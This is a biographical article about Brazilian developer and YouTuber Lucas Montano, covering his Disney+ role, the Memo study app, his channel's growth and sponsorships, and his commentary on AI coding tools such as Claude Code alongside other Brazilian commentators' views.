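# Lucas Montano: Brazilian software developer and YouTuber

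## Career as a software developer

Lucas Montano is a Brazilian software developer who runs a Portuguese-language YouTube channel about programming. His public profiles in 2024 and 2025 also listed a job in Disney's streaming business. Nearly everything known about his career comes from Montano himself, through his GitHub profile, the channel description that appears in vidIQ's *Lucas Montano YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), and an interview with host Patrick Akil in Beyond Coding Podcast's *Insights from App Development to Content Creation with Lucas Montano*. None of these sources independently confirms his job titles.

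### Employment

In his YouTube channel description, as it stood on 18 May 2025, Montano writes that he has been coding since 2002. He does not say that he was paid for it then, so his career as a programmer may have begun later.

The next dated record of his career is from more than two decades later. In a May 2024 copy of his GitHub profile, Montano listed Disney Streaming Services as his employer and Amsterdam as his location. By May 2025 he was describing himself to YouTube viewers as Lead Engineer at Disney+, the company's video subscription service. He gave no job title on GitHub, so the two records don't show whether he was promoted. A lead engineer is usually a senior programmer who sets the technical direction for a team and still writes code, but companies use the title loosely, and Montano does not say how many people he led or which part of Disney+ he worked on.

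vidIQ lists the channel's location as Brazil, which looks like a contradiction and probably isn't one. A YouTube channel's country is a setting that its owner chooses, and it need not match where the owner lives.

Neither profile names an employer before Disney or dates the start of the Amsterdam job, and neither reaches into 2026.

### App development

Montano appears to work on mobile apps, judging by his podcast interview with Akil. The episode is undated, but the podcast listing places it beside episodes from 6 and 13 November 2024, which suggests late 2024. The two spent roughly the first sixteen minutes on app work, beginning with about three minutes on how Montano got into it. The published outline contains only chapter titles, so it gives the topics they discussed but not their opinions.

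They started the technical part with native apps and changes in iOS, Apple's phone operating system. Developers write a native app for a single operating system, such as Android or iOS, with that system's own tools. A company that wants native apps on both generally has to build and maintain two programs.

Akil and Montano then discussed the difficulties of the work, including a chapter of about three minutes on supporting many different devices. Phones differ in screen size, memory, processor speed and operating system version, so an app that works well on the developer's own phone may be slow or badly laid out on someone else's.

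Another chapter covered both testing and updating. Apps are harder to update than websites. A website's owner can replace a faulty page for everyone at once, but an app developer has to send a new version through an app store and wait for people to install it. Some never do, so the old version stays in use alongside the new one.

A short chapter between those two is titled "Senior app developers are experts at profiling apps". Profiling means measuring where a running program spends its time and memory, to find what slows it down. If a list stutters when the user scrolls, for example, the cause might be the images, the database, or a calculation that the app needlessly repeats for every row. A developer who guesses can spend days improving the wrong one. A profiler records how long each part of the program takes, so the developer can start with the slowest.

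### Memo

Memo, a free study app for programmers, is the best documented of the software projects linked to Montano. He promotes it in his channel description as an app for helping users remember what they study. According to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the code repository dates from 2 March 2021 and was last changed on 29 July 2024. By April 2025, about 1,840 GitHub users had starred the project, roughly the equivalent of bookmarking it. Memo is open source, with a permissive licence that allows anyone to read, copy and alter the code.

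Memo uses spaced repetition, a study method that repeats each question when the learner is about to forget the answer. The app groups its question cards into collections by subject. Early collections covered getting started with Git (the standard program for tracking changes to code), the basics of Apple's programming language Swift, and the tools around Flutter, the toolkit Memo's developers used.

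The project's release notes, in olmps' *Releases*, make it possible to follow a card through the app. (olmps is the GitHub account that owns the code.)

1. The user picks a collection from one of two lists. Explore holds the collections in which at least one card is still undone. Once the user has completed every card at least once, the collection moves to Review.
2. The app shows a card, and the user tries to recall the answer.
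3. The user marks how difficult the card was. Since version 0.2.0 that choice leads straight to the next card; before then the user had to confirm it.
4. The app stores the answer. A progress page shows the total time spent studying and the percentage of cards that received each difficulty rating.

The app feeds those stored answers into a forgetting-curve algorithm that adjusts later practice sessions, according to *Memo*, a portfolio entry by one of the app's designers (Quadros, 2024). A forgetting curve describes how the chance of remembering something falls over time. Its simplest textbook form is R = e^(−t/S), where R is the probability of recall, t is the time since the last review and S is the strength of the memory.

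If a card has a strength of 10 days and should return when the chance of recall has dropped to 80%, solving for t gives 10 × ln(1/0.8), or about 2.2 days. If a correct answer then doubles the strength to 20 days, the next gap also doubles, to about 4.5 days. A card that the learner keeps getting wrong stays at a low strength and keeps coming back soon. Quadros names the type of algorithm but doesn't give its formula, so these numbers illustrate the method and are not Memo's settings.

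Memo's developers wrote it in Flutter and intended it only for Android and iOS, according to its introductory file. Google's Flutter lets a team write one program for both systems instead of a separate native app for each, which spares a small volunteer project duplicate work.

The developers still had to deal with device problems. In the summer of 2021, one person reported a stutter on first opening a collection, and another reported poor performance on a Samsung tablet. Both reports were still open in olmps' public issue list in spring 2024. In version 0.2.0, the developers had tried to fix such problems by replacing an oval colour gradient with a simpler one, removing an animation, and including ready-made shaders in the app. Shaders are small graphics programs, and an animation can stutter the first time it runs if the phone has to prepare them then. The developers described the shader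 change only as a "possible fix".

The same release also fixed buttons that overlapped on small screens. It raised the minimum supported version of each operating system by one, apparently because third-party components that Memo used required it. This trade-off is common in app development, where adopting a new component can mean dropping support for the oldest phones.

#### Who built it

Bruno Sartori Quadros, who describes himself as a founding designer, designed the app's look and navigation. Jonata Corrêa Dos Santos posted the launch announcement, *Memo*, on Product Hunt, a site where makers present new products. A later Product Hunt post about a free design kit for the app uses the words "we have built", which suggests that Corrêa was also on the team.

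The programming plans came largely from two GitHub accounts, matuella and ggirotto. On 19 July 2021 matuella opened thirteen issues about moving Memo to a server, with user accounts, database security rules and backups. The early app read its collections from files on the phone, so the move would have required a substantial rebuild. In spring 2024 the main issue showed 4 of 16 tasks complete. In October 2021 ggirotto added plans for a text editor and for a way to create new collections.

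Montano does not appear among the people who opened entries on that list. This is only weak evidence about who wrote the code, since a programmer can contribute a lot without opening an issue, but it does not support the idea that he was the main developer. There is better evidence that he had a different role. Memo's project page lists three sponsors (a free coding course, a business podcast and a publishing platform), and in the copy held by ecosyste.ms, the links to all three contain Montano's name. Companies commonly use personalised links like these to count the visitors a promoter sends them, so the sponsorship most likely came through Montano and his audience.

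Quadros adds that a series of videos and articles documented Memo's development from conception to implementation, but does not say who made them. Montano is an obvious candidate because he is a YouTuber with an audience of programmers, but that is an inference. The public information supports calling him Memo's promoter and probably the person who brought in its sponsors, but not its author.

### Smaller projects

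Two other pieces of software are easier to connect to Montano, because he pinned them to the top of his own GitHub profile.

One is an interpreter for the Rinha de Compiler (roughly, "compiler cockfight"), a programming contest. An interpreter runs code directly, while a compiler first translates the whole program into another form, often the machine's own instructions, for the computer to run afterwards.

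An interpreter given the instruction to print 2 + 3 × 4 first splits it into a command, three numbers and two operators. It then arranges these into a tree that records which operation belongs inside which, so that the multiplication happens before the addition. Finally, it works through the tree from the innermost part outwards, gets 12, then 14, and prints the answer. Variables, functions and conditions need similar treatment, so even a very small language makes a decent exercise. Writing an interpreter is also far from the usual work of a mobile developer, who relies on compilers every day but rarely has to build one.

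In a one-line description, Montano calls the project a JavaScript interpreter, which most naturally means one written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, rather than one that runs JavaScript programs. He does not mention how the entry did.

The other pinned project is a tool that helps YouTubers manage the links in their video descriptions. Creators usually link to sponsors, courses and social media accounts in each video's description. When an address changes or a sponsorship ends, the old link stays in every description until someone edits it. vidIQ counted 990 videos on Montano's channel in May 2025, and updating that many descriptions by hand would take days.

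## How the YouTube channel grew and what it covers

Montano opened his YouTube account on 3 October 2011. By 18 May 2025, the date of the latest available count, he had 356,000 subscribers and 990 videos, according to vidIQ. The videos had 34.15 million views, an average of about 34,500 each.

The channel's opening date doesn't show when Montano started making programming videos, since many people open an account years before they upload anything. vidIQ doesn't list the date of his first video.

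### Growth

In May 2025 Montano was uploading 4.75 videos a week with an average length of 18.9 minutes, or about 90 minutes of video a week. At that rate he would have made the channel's 990 videos in four years. The account was more than thirteen years old, so he must have published far less, or nothing at all, for long stretches.

vidIQ's figures also allow a comparison between the channel's pace in spring 2025 and its average since 2011.

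| | Total on 18 May 2025 | Average per 30 days since October 2011 | Pace in spring 2025, per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 990 | 6 | 20 |
| Views | 34.15 million | 206,000 | 898,000 |
| New subscribers | 356,000 | 2,100 | 3,000 |

Uploads were running at more than three times their long-run average and views at more than four times, but new subscribers at only about one and a half times. The channel had gained roughly ten subscribers per thousand views over its whole life, but only about three per thousand in the last month of the record. The monthly figure is rough because vidIQ rounds subscribers to the nearest thousand, but rounding can't explain a gap this large. The most likely reason is that by 2025 much of the viewing came from existing subscribers.

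At 3,000 new subscribers a month, Montano would have passed 400,000 in the summer of 2026. This estimate is based on one month's growth, and one popular video could make it wrong.

Daily views ranged from 7,609 on 17 May to 65,936 on 22 April. The four Mondays in the record each had between 11,700 and 14,600 views, while the four Wednesdays had between 34,000 and 50,000. One possible explanation is that Montano uploads mostly during the working week and new videos get much of their audience in the first day or two, but vidIQ doesn't list upload dates.

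Montano's potential audience in Brazil is much larger than the one he has. More than 8.3 million Brazilian developers had GitHub accounts in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Brasil alcança 8,3 milhões de desenvolvedores registrados no GitHub* (Gonçalves, 2026). His 2025 subscriber count equals about 4% of that number. This is not his share of the market, since some subscribers will have no GitHub account and some will live outside Brazil.

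The 8.3 million registered developers also include many people who rarely program. Gonçalves reports that Brazilians sent code to GitHub about 13.5 million times in that quarter, or fewer than two times per registered developer. A working programmer may send code several times a day. Even if the count leaves out some private work, many of the accounts probably belong to students, hobbyists and people who signed up once and left. That may suit Montano, because beginners seem to be the viewers he most wants to reach.

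### Subjects

Montano doesn't commit himself to a subject. "Falo sobre o que quero", he writes in his channel description: "I talk about whatever I want."

His own choice of the channel's best videos is much narrower. He lists eight in the description of a video about job advertisements, reproduced in Video Highlight's *Procura-se Programador MEIO DECENTE* ("Wanted: HALF-DECENT programmer"). Four have "junior" in the title. One is about when a programmer can claim to be a junior, two are about what companies expect a junior to know, and the fourth's title translates as "My *carteira de trabalho* as a junior, mid-level and senior programmer". A *carteira de trabalho* is the official record of a Brazilian worker's formal jobs, so Montano apparently used his own to show how a programming career progresses.

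Two more titles are about learning to program, including "programming is hard (few manage to learn)". In another video he reacts to developers' CVs. The last is titled "2023 Programmers", which doesn't make its subject clear.

None of the eight videos appears to teach a particular programming language or tool, and none of the titles mentions working abroad, although Montano had a job in Amsterdam. The eight are less than 1% of the channel's videos, and he presumably picked them for newcomers, so they are better evidence of how he wants to introduce himself than of what he usually makes.

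Others classify the channel similarly. vidIQ lists it under "Lifestyle". A volunteer-run list of Brazilian technology YouTubers, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-brazilian-youtubers*, has Montano as the only entry under "Life skills", although it also has headings for general programming and mobile development. The list marks him as a verified YouTuber who posts every week.

The job-advertisement video is the only one of these whose contents are known in any detail, and that detail comes from a machine-generated summary that may misreport what the speaker said. The video is undated. Its description mentions a 2023 video, which suggests a date around then, but YouTubers can edit descriptions at any time, and Montano built a tool for managing the links in them.

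According to the summary, Montano discusses how hard it is to find a decent programmer and says many entrepreneurs struggle to find a technical co-founder. He warns that the job is risky because when startups fail, they often let their first programmers go. He advises newcomers to learn as much as they can before launching a product, and to improve existing things instead of only making new ones. He also says people applying for remote work should express an interest in working remotely, and not only as freelancers.

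Some of these opinions may not be Montano's. The second half of the video's title means "reacting to clueless job ads", and in a reaction video the presenter reads someone else's material aloud and comments on it. The complaint about the shortage of decent programmers sounds more like an employer's than that of someone mocking employers. The summary also attributes a suggestion about searching on LinkedIn to "other commenters", which suggests that Montano was reading out replies to a post. The warning to co-founders is more likely his own, since it favors the programmer.

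Reaction videos are also quick to make. The advertisement or CV provides the structure, so the presenter needs little more than experience and an opinion. That would help explain how Montano could publish almost five videos a week while working full-time as an engineer. He also works on the channel with his wife, which he discusses in one chapter of his interview on the Beyond Coding Podcast.

### From idea to video

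That interview has the best outline of how Montano thinks about making videos. It most likely came out on 6 March 2024. Akil's *Beyond Coding* episode list places it two episodes before an interview with Elias Nogueira. A dated version of the list puts the Nogueira episode on 20 March 2024, with new episodes scheduled for every Wednesday.

Akil and Montano discussed app development for sixteen minutes, then turned to YouTube in a chapter called "Content is the new app". The title probably means that developers can now make videos for the public as well as programs, and may find an audience faster with videos. Montano's GitHub headline gives the two activities equal weight: "Building great products & creating content".

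Their main example was a giveaway by MrBeast, the American YouTuber Jimmy Donaldson. In January 2024 MrBeast announced that his first video on the social network X had earned more than $250,000 (Fortune, 2024). He called the figure "a bit of a facade", because he thought advertisers had noticed the attention the video was getting and bought ads on it. According to Vij, a journalist at LADbible, he offered on 22 January to give the money away to ten random people who reposted his message and followed him. Each would get $25,000, and he would pick them in 72 hours. The interview outline doesn't date the giveaway it refers to, but this one was on X and took place about six weeks before the episode.

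Akil introduced the giveaway as a practical tech challenge, and the two spent four and a half minutes breaking it down. The outline doesn't include Montano's solution, but the draw would appeal to a programmer because it is harder than it sounds.

The obvious method is to download the list of people who reposted the message and the list of people who follow MrBeast, keep the names that appear on both, and choose ten at random. For an account with millions of followers, most of that work is unnecessary. A program can instead do the following:

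1. Pick one person at random from those who reposted.
2. Check whether that person follows MrBeast. If so, keep the name; if not, discard it.
3. Repeat, without picking anyone twice, until there are ten names.

The draw is still fair because everyone who reposted and follows him has the same chance of being picked. If half of those who reposted also follow him, the program needs only about twenty checks.

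It still needs the full list of reposts, which can be slow to collect. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2 million people reposted the message and that X released 100 names per request and allowed one request a minute. Collecting every name would take almost 14 days. In 72 hours the program would get 432,000 names, about a fifth of the total. If X supplied the newest reposts first, anyone who had entered early would have no chance of winning. Fake accounts are another problem, since a person with fifty accounts can enter fifty times.

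The next chapter of the interview, titled "Real life constraints", is about two and a half minutes long and may cover limits of this kind.

The giveaway also fits the topics Akil and Montano discussed next: where he gets ideas, educating and entertaining at the same time, and learning technology through projects. A $250,000 prize draw gives viewers a reason to click even if they have never thought about random sampling. They could then learn about sampling, request limits and fraud from the video without sitting through a lesson.

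They spent longer, more than three minutes, on being comfortable sharing what one is still learning. Montano could hardly make five videos a week if he had to master every subject before filming. The drawback of learning in public is that viewers may get a first attempt instead of an expert's answer. Near the end of the interview they returned to projects, with a chapter on YouTube as a platform for them and a shorter one on publishing the projects' code.

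### Memberships, community and courses

Montano links to several other things from the channel, including a paid monthly YouTube membership that offers exclusive live streams and "aulas" (lessons). The quotation marks are his own, perhaps to signal that these aren't formal classes. The interview covers memberships for only 42 seconds, just before the closing remarks.

He also runs a community on the chat service Discord, where viewers can keep talking to each other between uploads. Another link leads to a site called Stupid Button Club, which he describes only as "Tu não vai entender" ("You won't get it").

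Montano links to a course site, appacademy.dev, and this is the most important of his links for judging his career advice. He labels it "Vendedor de Curso" (course seller), probably as a joke at his own expense, since Brazilian programmers often use the phrase to mock influencers who make their money from teaching rather than programming.

Whether or not it was a joke, it points to a real conflict of interest. Someone who sells programming courses does better when viewers believe that programming is a good career and that more study will get them into it. The seller therefore has a reason to exaggerate how good the job market is, and to blame failed job searches on missing skills when the cause may be a lack of vacancies. A video saying that few people manage to learn programming isn't an obvious sales pitch, although a course can look more valuable if the subject looks hard.

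Sponsorship raises a similar question. The video on job ads, in which Montano advises viewers on how to apply for remote work, includes a message from Agilize, an online accounting service for freelancers and small businesses. Through a link with Montano's name in it, viewers could register a company for free if they took an annual plan, and get half off the first two months. Many Brazilian programmers work as contractors through their own companies, particularly for foreign clients, and need an accountant to do so. Montano's advice may be sound, but Agilize stood to gain if viewers followed it and became contractors.

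## AI as a subject and a tool on the channel

By early 2024, Montano was discussing AI in public and apparently using it to run his channel. His interview on the Beyond Coding Podcast, most likely from March of that year, has a chapter on AI in software development and another called "Lucas has an AI team member". The two chapters last a little over six minutes, about an eighth of the conversation.

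Montano may have started making videos about AI earlier, since a programming channel had an obvious reason to cover ChatGPT when OpenAI released it in November 2022, but no dated video shows that he did. Video Highlight reproduces his own list of the channel's eight best videos, and none of the titles mentions AI, though he probably drew up the list in 2023 or later. The list is weak evidence against earlier AI videos, because he seems to have chosen its videos for beginners.

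The next item that can be dated is a video about Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from around May 2026. If Montano kept up his spring 2025 pace, he uploaded more than 500 videos between the interview and that video. There is no count of how many covered AI, so it is unknown when AI became a regular subject.

### The AI "team member"

Akil and Montano discussed the AI team member for three minutes, right after a chapter on Montano's work with his wife. They had already covered AI in software development. This order suggests that they were talking about how the channel is made, and that the AI had some role in making it.

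The outline doesn't indicate what the job was. In early 2024, a YouTuber could have used a language model to suggest titles, draft descriptions or sort through comments, but it would be a guess to say that Montano used one for any of these, or what he and his wife kept for themselves.

It is also unclear whether he built the software or subscribed to it. The conversation then turned to projects, which makes it a little more likely that he built it. If he did, he didn't feature it on GitHub, where neither of the two projects he had pinned in May 2024 has a description that mentions AI.

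### The 2026 video about Claude

The video's title, "Claude não gera mais código como antes", means "Claude no longer generates code as it used to". The only account of its contents is a machine-generated summary, ChatYT's *Claude não gera mais código como antes*, which names Montano as the speaker. Like the summary of the job-advertisement video, it may contain errors, and it mixes his points with first-person reflections that don't appear to be his.

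The summary also contradicts itself at least once. Montano apparently discussed a contest between people and robots made by Figure AI, which develops humanoid robots. The summary describes the contest as package sorting in one place and coding in another. Package sorting is far more plausible for a robot with arms. People reportedly did better over short periods and adapted more easily, while the robots could keep going for longer. These details come only from the summary, and even if they are right, a robot's stamina in a warehouse isn't evidence of how well a language model writes code.

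Montano then seems to have turned to automation in general. The summary mentions universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a possible cushion against job losses. It notes that Elon Musk supports the idea but doesn't establish that Montano does. Montano also reportedly questioned whether machines are sustainable, given the energy they use and the lithium in their batteries.

Four points concern programming more directly:

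- AI often writes code that is more complex than it needs to be, and therefore harder to maintain.
- AI can find bugs that people miss.
- AI needs such detailed specifications that it can add to a developer's work.
- Viewers should experiment with AI now, because commercial pressures may restrict access later.

None of this explains the video's title, which may refer to a run of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, which uses a language model to write, change or check code on a programmer's instructions. Users had reported weaker answers, repetition and forgotten context. In April 2026 Anthropic traced these problems to three separate changes in the product, according to *Claude Code*, a blog post by 404 Logica Nao Encontrada. The company found no fault in the systems that run the model. The timing fits Montano's video, but the summary doesn't mention the complaints,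 and the title could just as well mean that Claude now works differently.

It may seem odd that a coding tool can get worse while its model stays the same. Fabio Akita, a Brazilian programmer who also had a YouTube channel, explains how these tools work in a February 2026 post on his blog, AkitaOnRails, in *RANT*. In outline:

1. The tool sends the model the programmer's request together with instructions that the programmer usually doesn't see.
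2. The model calls on the tool to search the code and bring back the relevant parts. A large program won't fit into the model's context, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Akita puts Claude's limit at about 200,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. The model writes a change. The tool runs other programs to check it and returns any errors, so that the model can try again.
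4. When the context is nearly full, the tool has the model summarise the work so far and starts again from that summary.

A bad change to the hidden instructions could affect every answer. If the summary in the last step leaves out something important, the model continues without it, and Claude seems to the programmer to have become forgetful.

Montano's advice to experiment while access lasts has some support. Subscribers to Claude's paid plans, including one at $100 a month, found that they were reaching their usage limits much faster than before, according to Alura's *Anthropic reduz limites de uso do Claude e gera revolta na comunidade*. Anthropic first described this as a bug, then confirmed that it had lowered the limits on purpose and told users to use Claude sparingly. Alura, a Brazilian company that sells programming courses, doesn't date the article, so it's unclear whether Montano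 had this episode in mind. The episode shows that a subscription can buy less from one week to the next, which is a reason to try the tools early and to avoid depending on a single one.

### Is AI-written code worse, and does it add work?

Needless complexity is easiest to see in a small job, such as checking whether a list contains the same name twice. One line of code can do this, but an AI coding tool might produce forty, with settings nobody asked for and handling for errors that can't happen. Both versions work, but the longer one is harder to change later because the programmer first has to understand all forty lines.

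Many professionals evidently consider AI-written code good enough. *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reported in February 2026, just after the two companies had launched new coding models, that software engineers at major tech companies were saying they had stopped writing code. Their accounts show how far they trusted the tools, but not how much time they were spending on instructions and checks instead.

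The developer of iximiuz Labs, a platform founded in 2023, reports that its code had reached about 100,000 lines after three years, then grew to around 150,000 during a burst of work with AI coding tools. AI wrote the great majority of the code added in the latest month. The developer says that none of it is "slop" and that most of the new features were non-trivial.

This is a useful counterexample to Montano's complaint because the code was for a working product with a history. But it is one developer's judgment of his own project, and he had no hand-written version of the same features to compare it with. The line count doesn't settle the matter either, because a program that grows by half may do half as much again, or it may often use forty lines where one would do.

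Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published figures that look different. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted on 27 December 2025, Cherny reported a month in which Claude Code wrote every line of his contributions:

| Measure | Total for 30 days |
|---|---|
| Pull requests (bundles of changes submitted to a project) | 259 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 497 |
| Lines added | 40,000 |
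| Lines removed | 38,000 |

That is almost nine pull requests a day, yet the code grew by only about 2,000 lines, so AI-written code doesn't have to make a codebase much larger. The figures don't show why Cherny removed so much code. He may have been clearing out old code or replacing AI-written code that was only a few days old. He doesn't give the number of bugs, and he was describing his own product.

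A proper test would give the same tasks to programmers with and without AI, count the hours spent on instructions and checking, and have other people maintain the results for several months. None of these accounts does that, but they still cast doubt on the general claim that AI code is too complex, at least for experienced developers using recent tools. The complaint also becomes outdated quickly. Cherny recalled that only a year earlier, Claude had struggled with basic commands and could work for only seconds or minutes at a time.

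Montano's point about specifications is stronger, although some of the extra work is old work moved to an earlier stage. Someone who asks for "a discount code box" in an online shop has not decided whether customers can combine two codes, whether a code applies to delivery, or what happens to the discount when a customer returns half the order. Programmers answer these questions as they go when they write code by hand, but with AI they have to answer them in advance or find out afterwards how the generated code handles them.

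Whether AI saves time depends largely on the size of the job. If a feature would take six hours by hand, and the programmer spends an hour describing it, ninety minutes checking the result and thirty minutes correcting it, AI saves three hours. For a ten-minute fix, five minutes of description and ten of checking would make AI slower. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a developer who reports a huge gain and another who complains of extra work can both be right.

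The claim about bugs is the least controversial of the four. Akita, who is scathing about much of the excitement over AI, agrees that language models are very good at finding some security and performance problems in old code, but says they never find all of them. They can still be valuable. If a human reviewer catches 70% of the bugs and an AI tool independently catches 60%, together they miss 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. The benefit is smaller if both tend to miss the same bugs.

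### Código Fonte TV and Fabio Akita

Two other Brazilian programming channels left clearer records of what their presenters thought about AI.

Vanessa Weber and Gabriel Fróes of Código Fonte TV spoke about AI in May 2023 at Insper, a university in São Paulo. They had already made at least one video about GitHub Copilot, the AI coding tool from GitHub and OpenAI, and Weber said it had become less faulty since then. At least one Brazilian programming channel was therefore covering AI coding tools by May 2023. This makes it more plausible that Montano also started covering them early, but it doesn't show when he started.

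Weber called Copilot a productivity tool and cited a GitHub survey in which users' perceived productivity improved by as much as 80%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because GitHub sells Copilot and people can feel faster without finishing more work. Fróes expected generative AI to change how programmers deal with code. He gave the modest example that it could produce the classic game Snake in fifteen minutes, as long as the request was no more complex than that.

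The two presenters seem more enthusiastic than Montano does in the summary of his Claude video, but they were discussing a much weaker tool three years earlier. By 2026 programmers had more to complain about, partly because AI was doing much more of their job.

Akita's post is closer in date to Montano's video and discusses some of the same topics. He says people misremember him as claiming that AI will never replace any programmer, when he actually claimed that it will never replace programmers like him. He expects it to eliminate narrow specialisms, especially front-end work (building the part of a website or app that users see), where he thinks companies had hired many people to write repetitive code.

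According to ChatYT, Montano treats detailed specification as a burden that AI adds. Akita argues on AkitaOnRails that it is part of a senior programmer's job, along with reviewing what comes back, recognising which parts need rewriting and knowing about the bugs that the model will miss. He wants programmers to work in small steps, checking, adjusting and saving each change before trying the next, and argues that the quality of the result depends directly on the person giving the instructions.

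Akita's weakest argument is that language models have almost reached their ceiling. He writes that each new generation costs more and improves less, and that only a fundamentally new design can change this. But Cherny and the iximiuz Labs developer describe enormous practical gains during 2025, when progress was supposedly slowing. In October 2026, Willison published a post about another "inflection point", this time in making games with AI. Akita would credit these gains to better training and better tools built on the same design, but that distinction hardly matters to a programmer whose work AI can now do.

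Akita says the hiring boom ended in late 2022 because a bubble was already bursting, and he calls AI "the last nail in the coffin". He is especially harsh about courses that promised to turn beginners into well-paid programmers within months, and compares their graduates to people who can boil instant noodles and call themselves chefs. Montano also sells courses, but Akita doesn't name him.

The important question for junior programmers, whom Montano seems most keen to reach, is how anyone becomes a senior if AI does the work that juniors used to learn from. Akita admits he doesn't have a full answer. He tells companies to keep hiring juniors because their seniors will eventually leave or retire, and he tells seniors to train their own replacements. He thinks juniors should learn to use AI while continuing to study programming, because someone who can't judge the code can't give good instructions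 for writing it.
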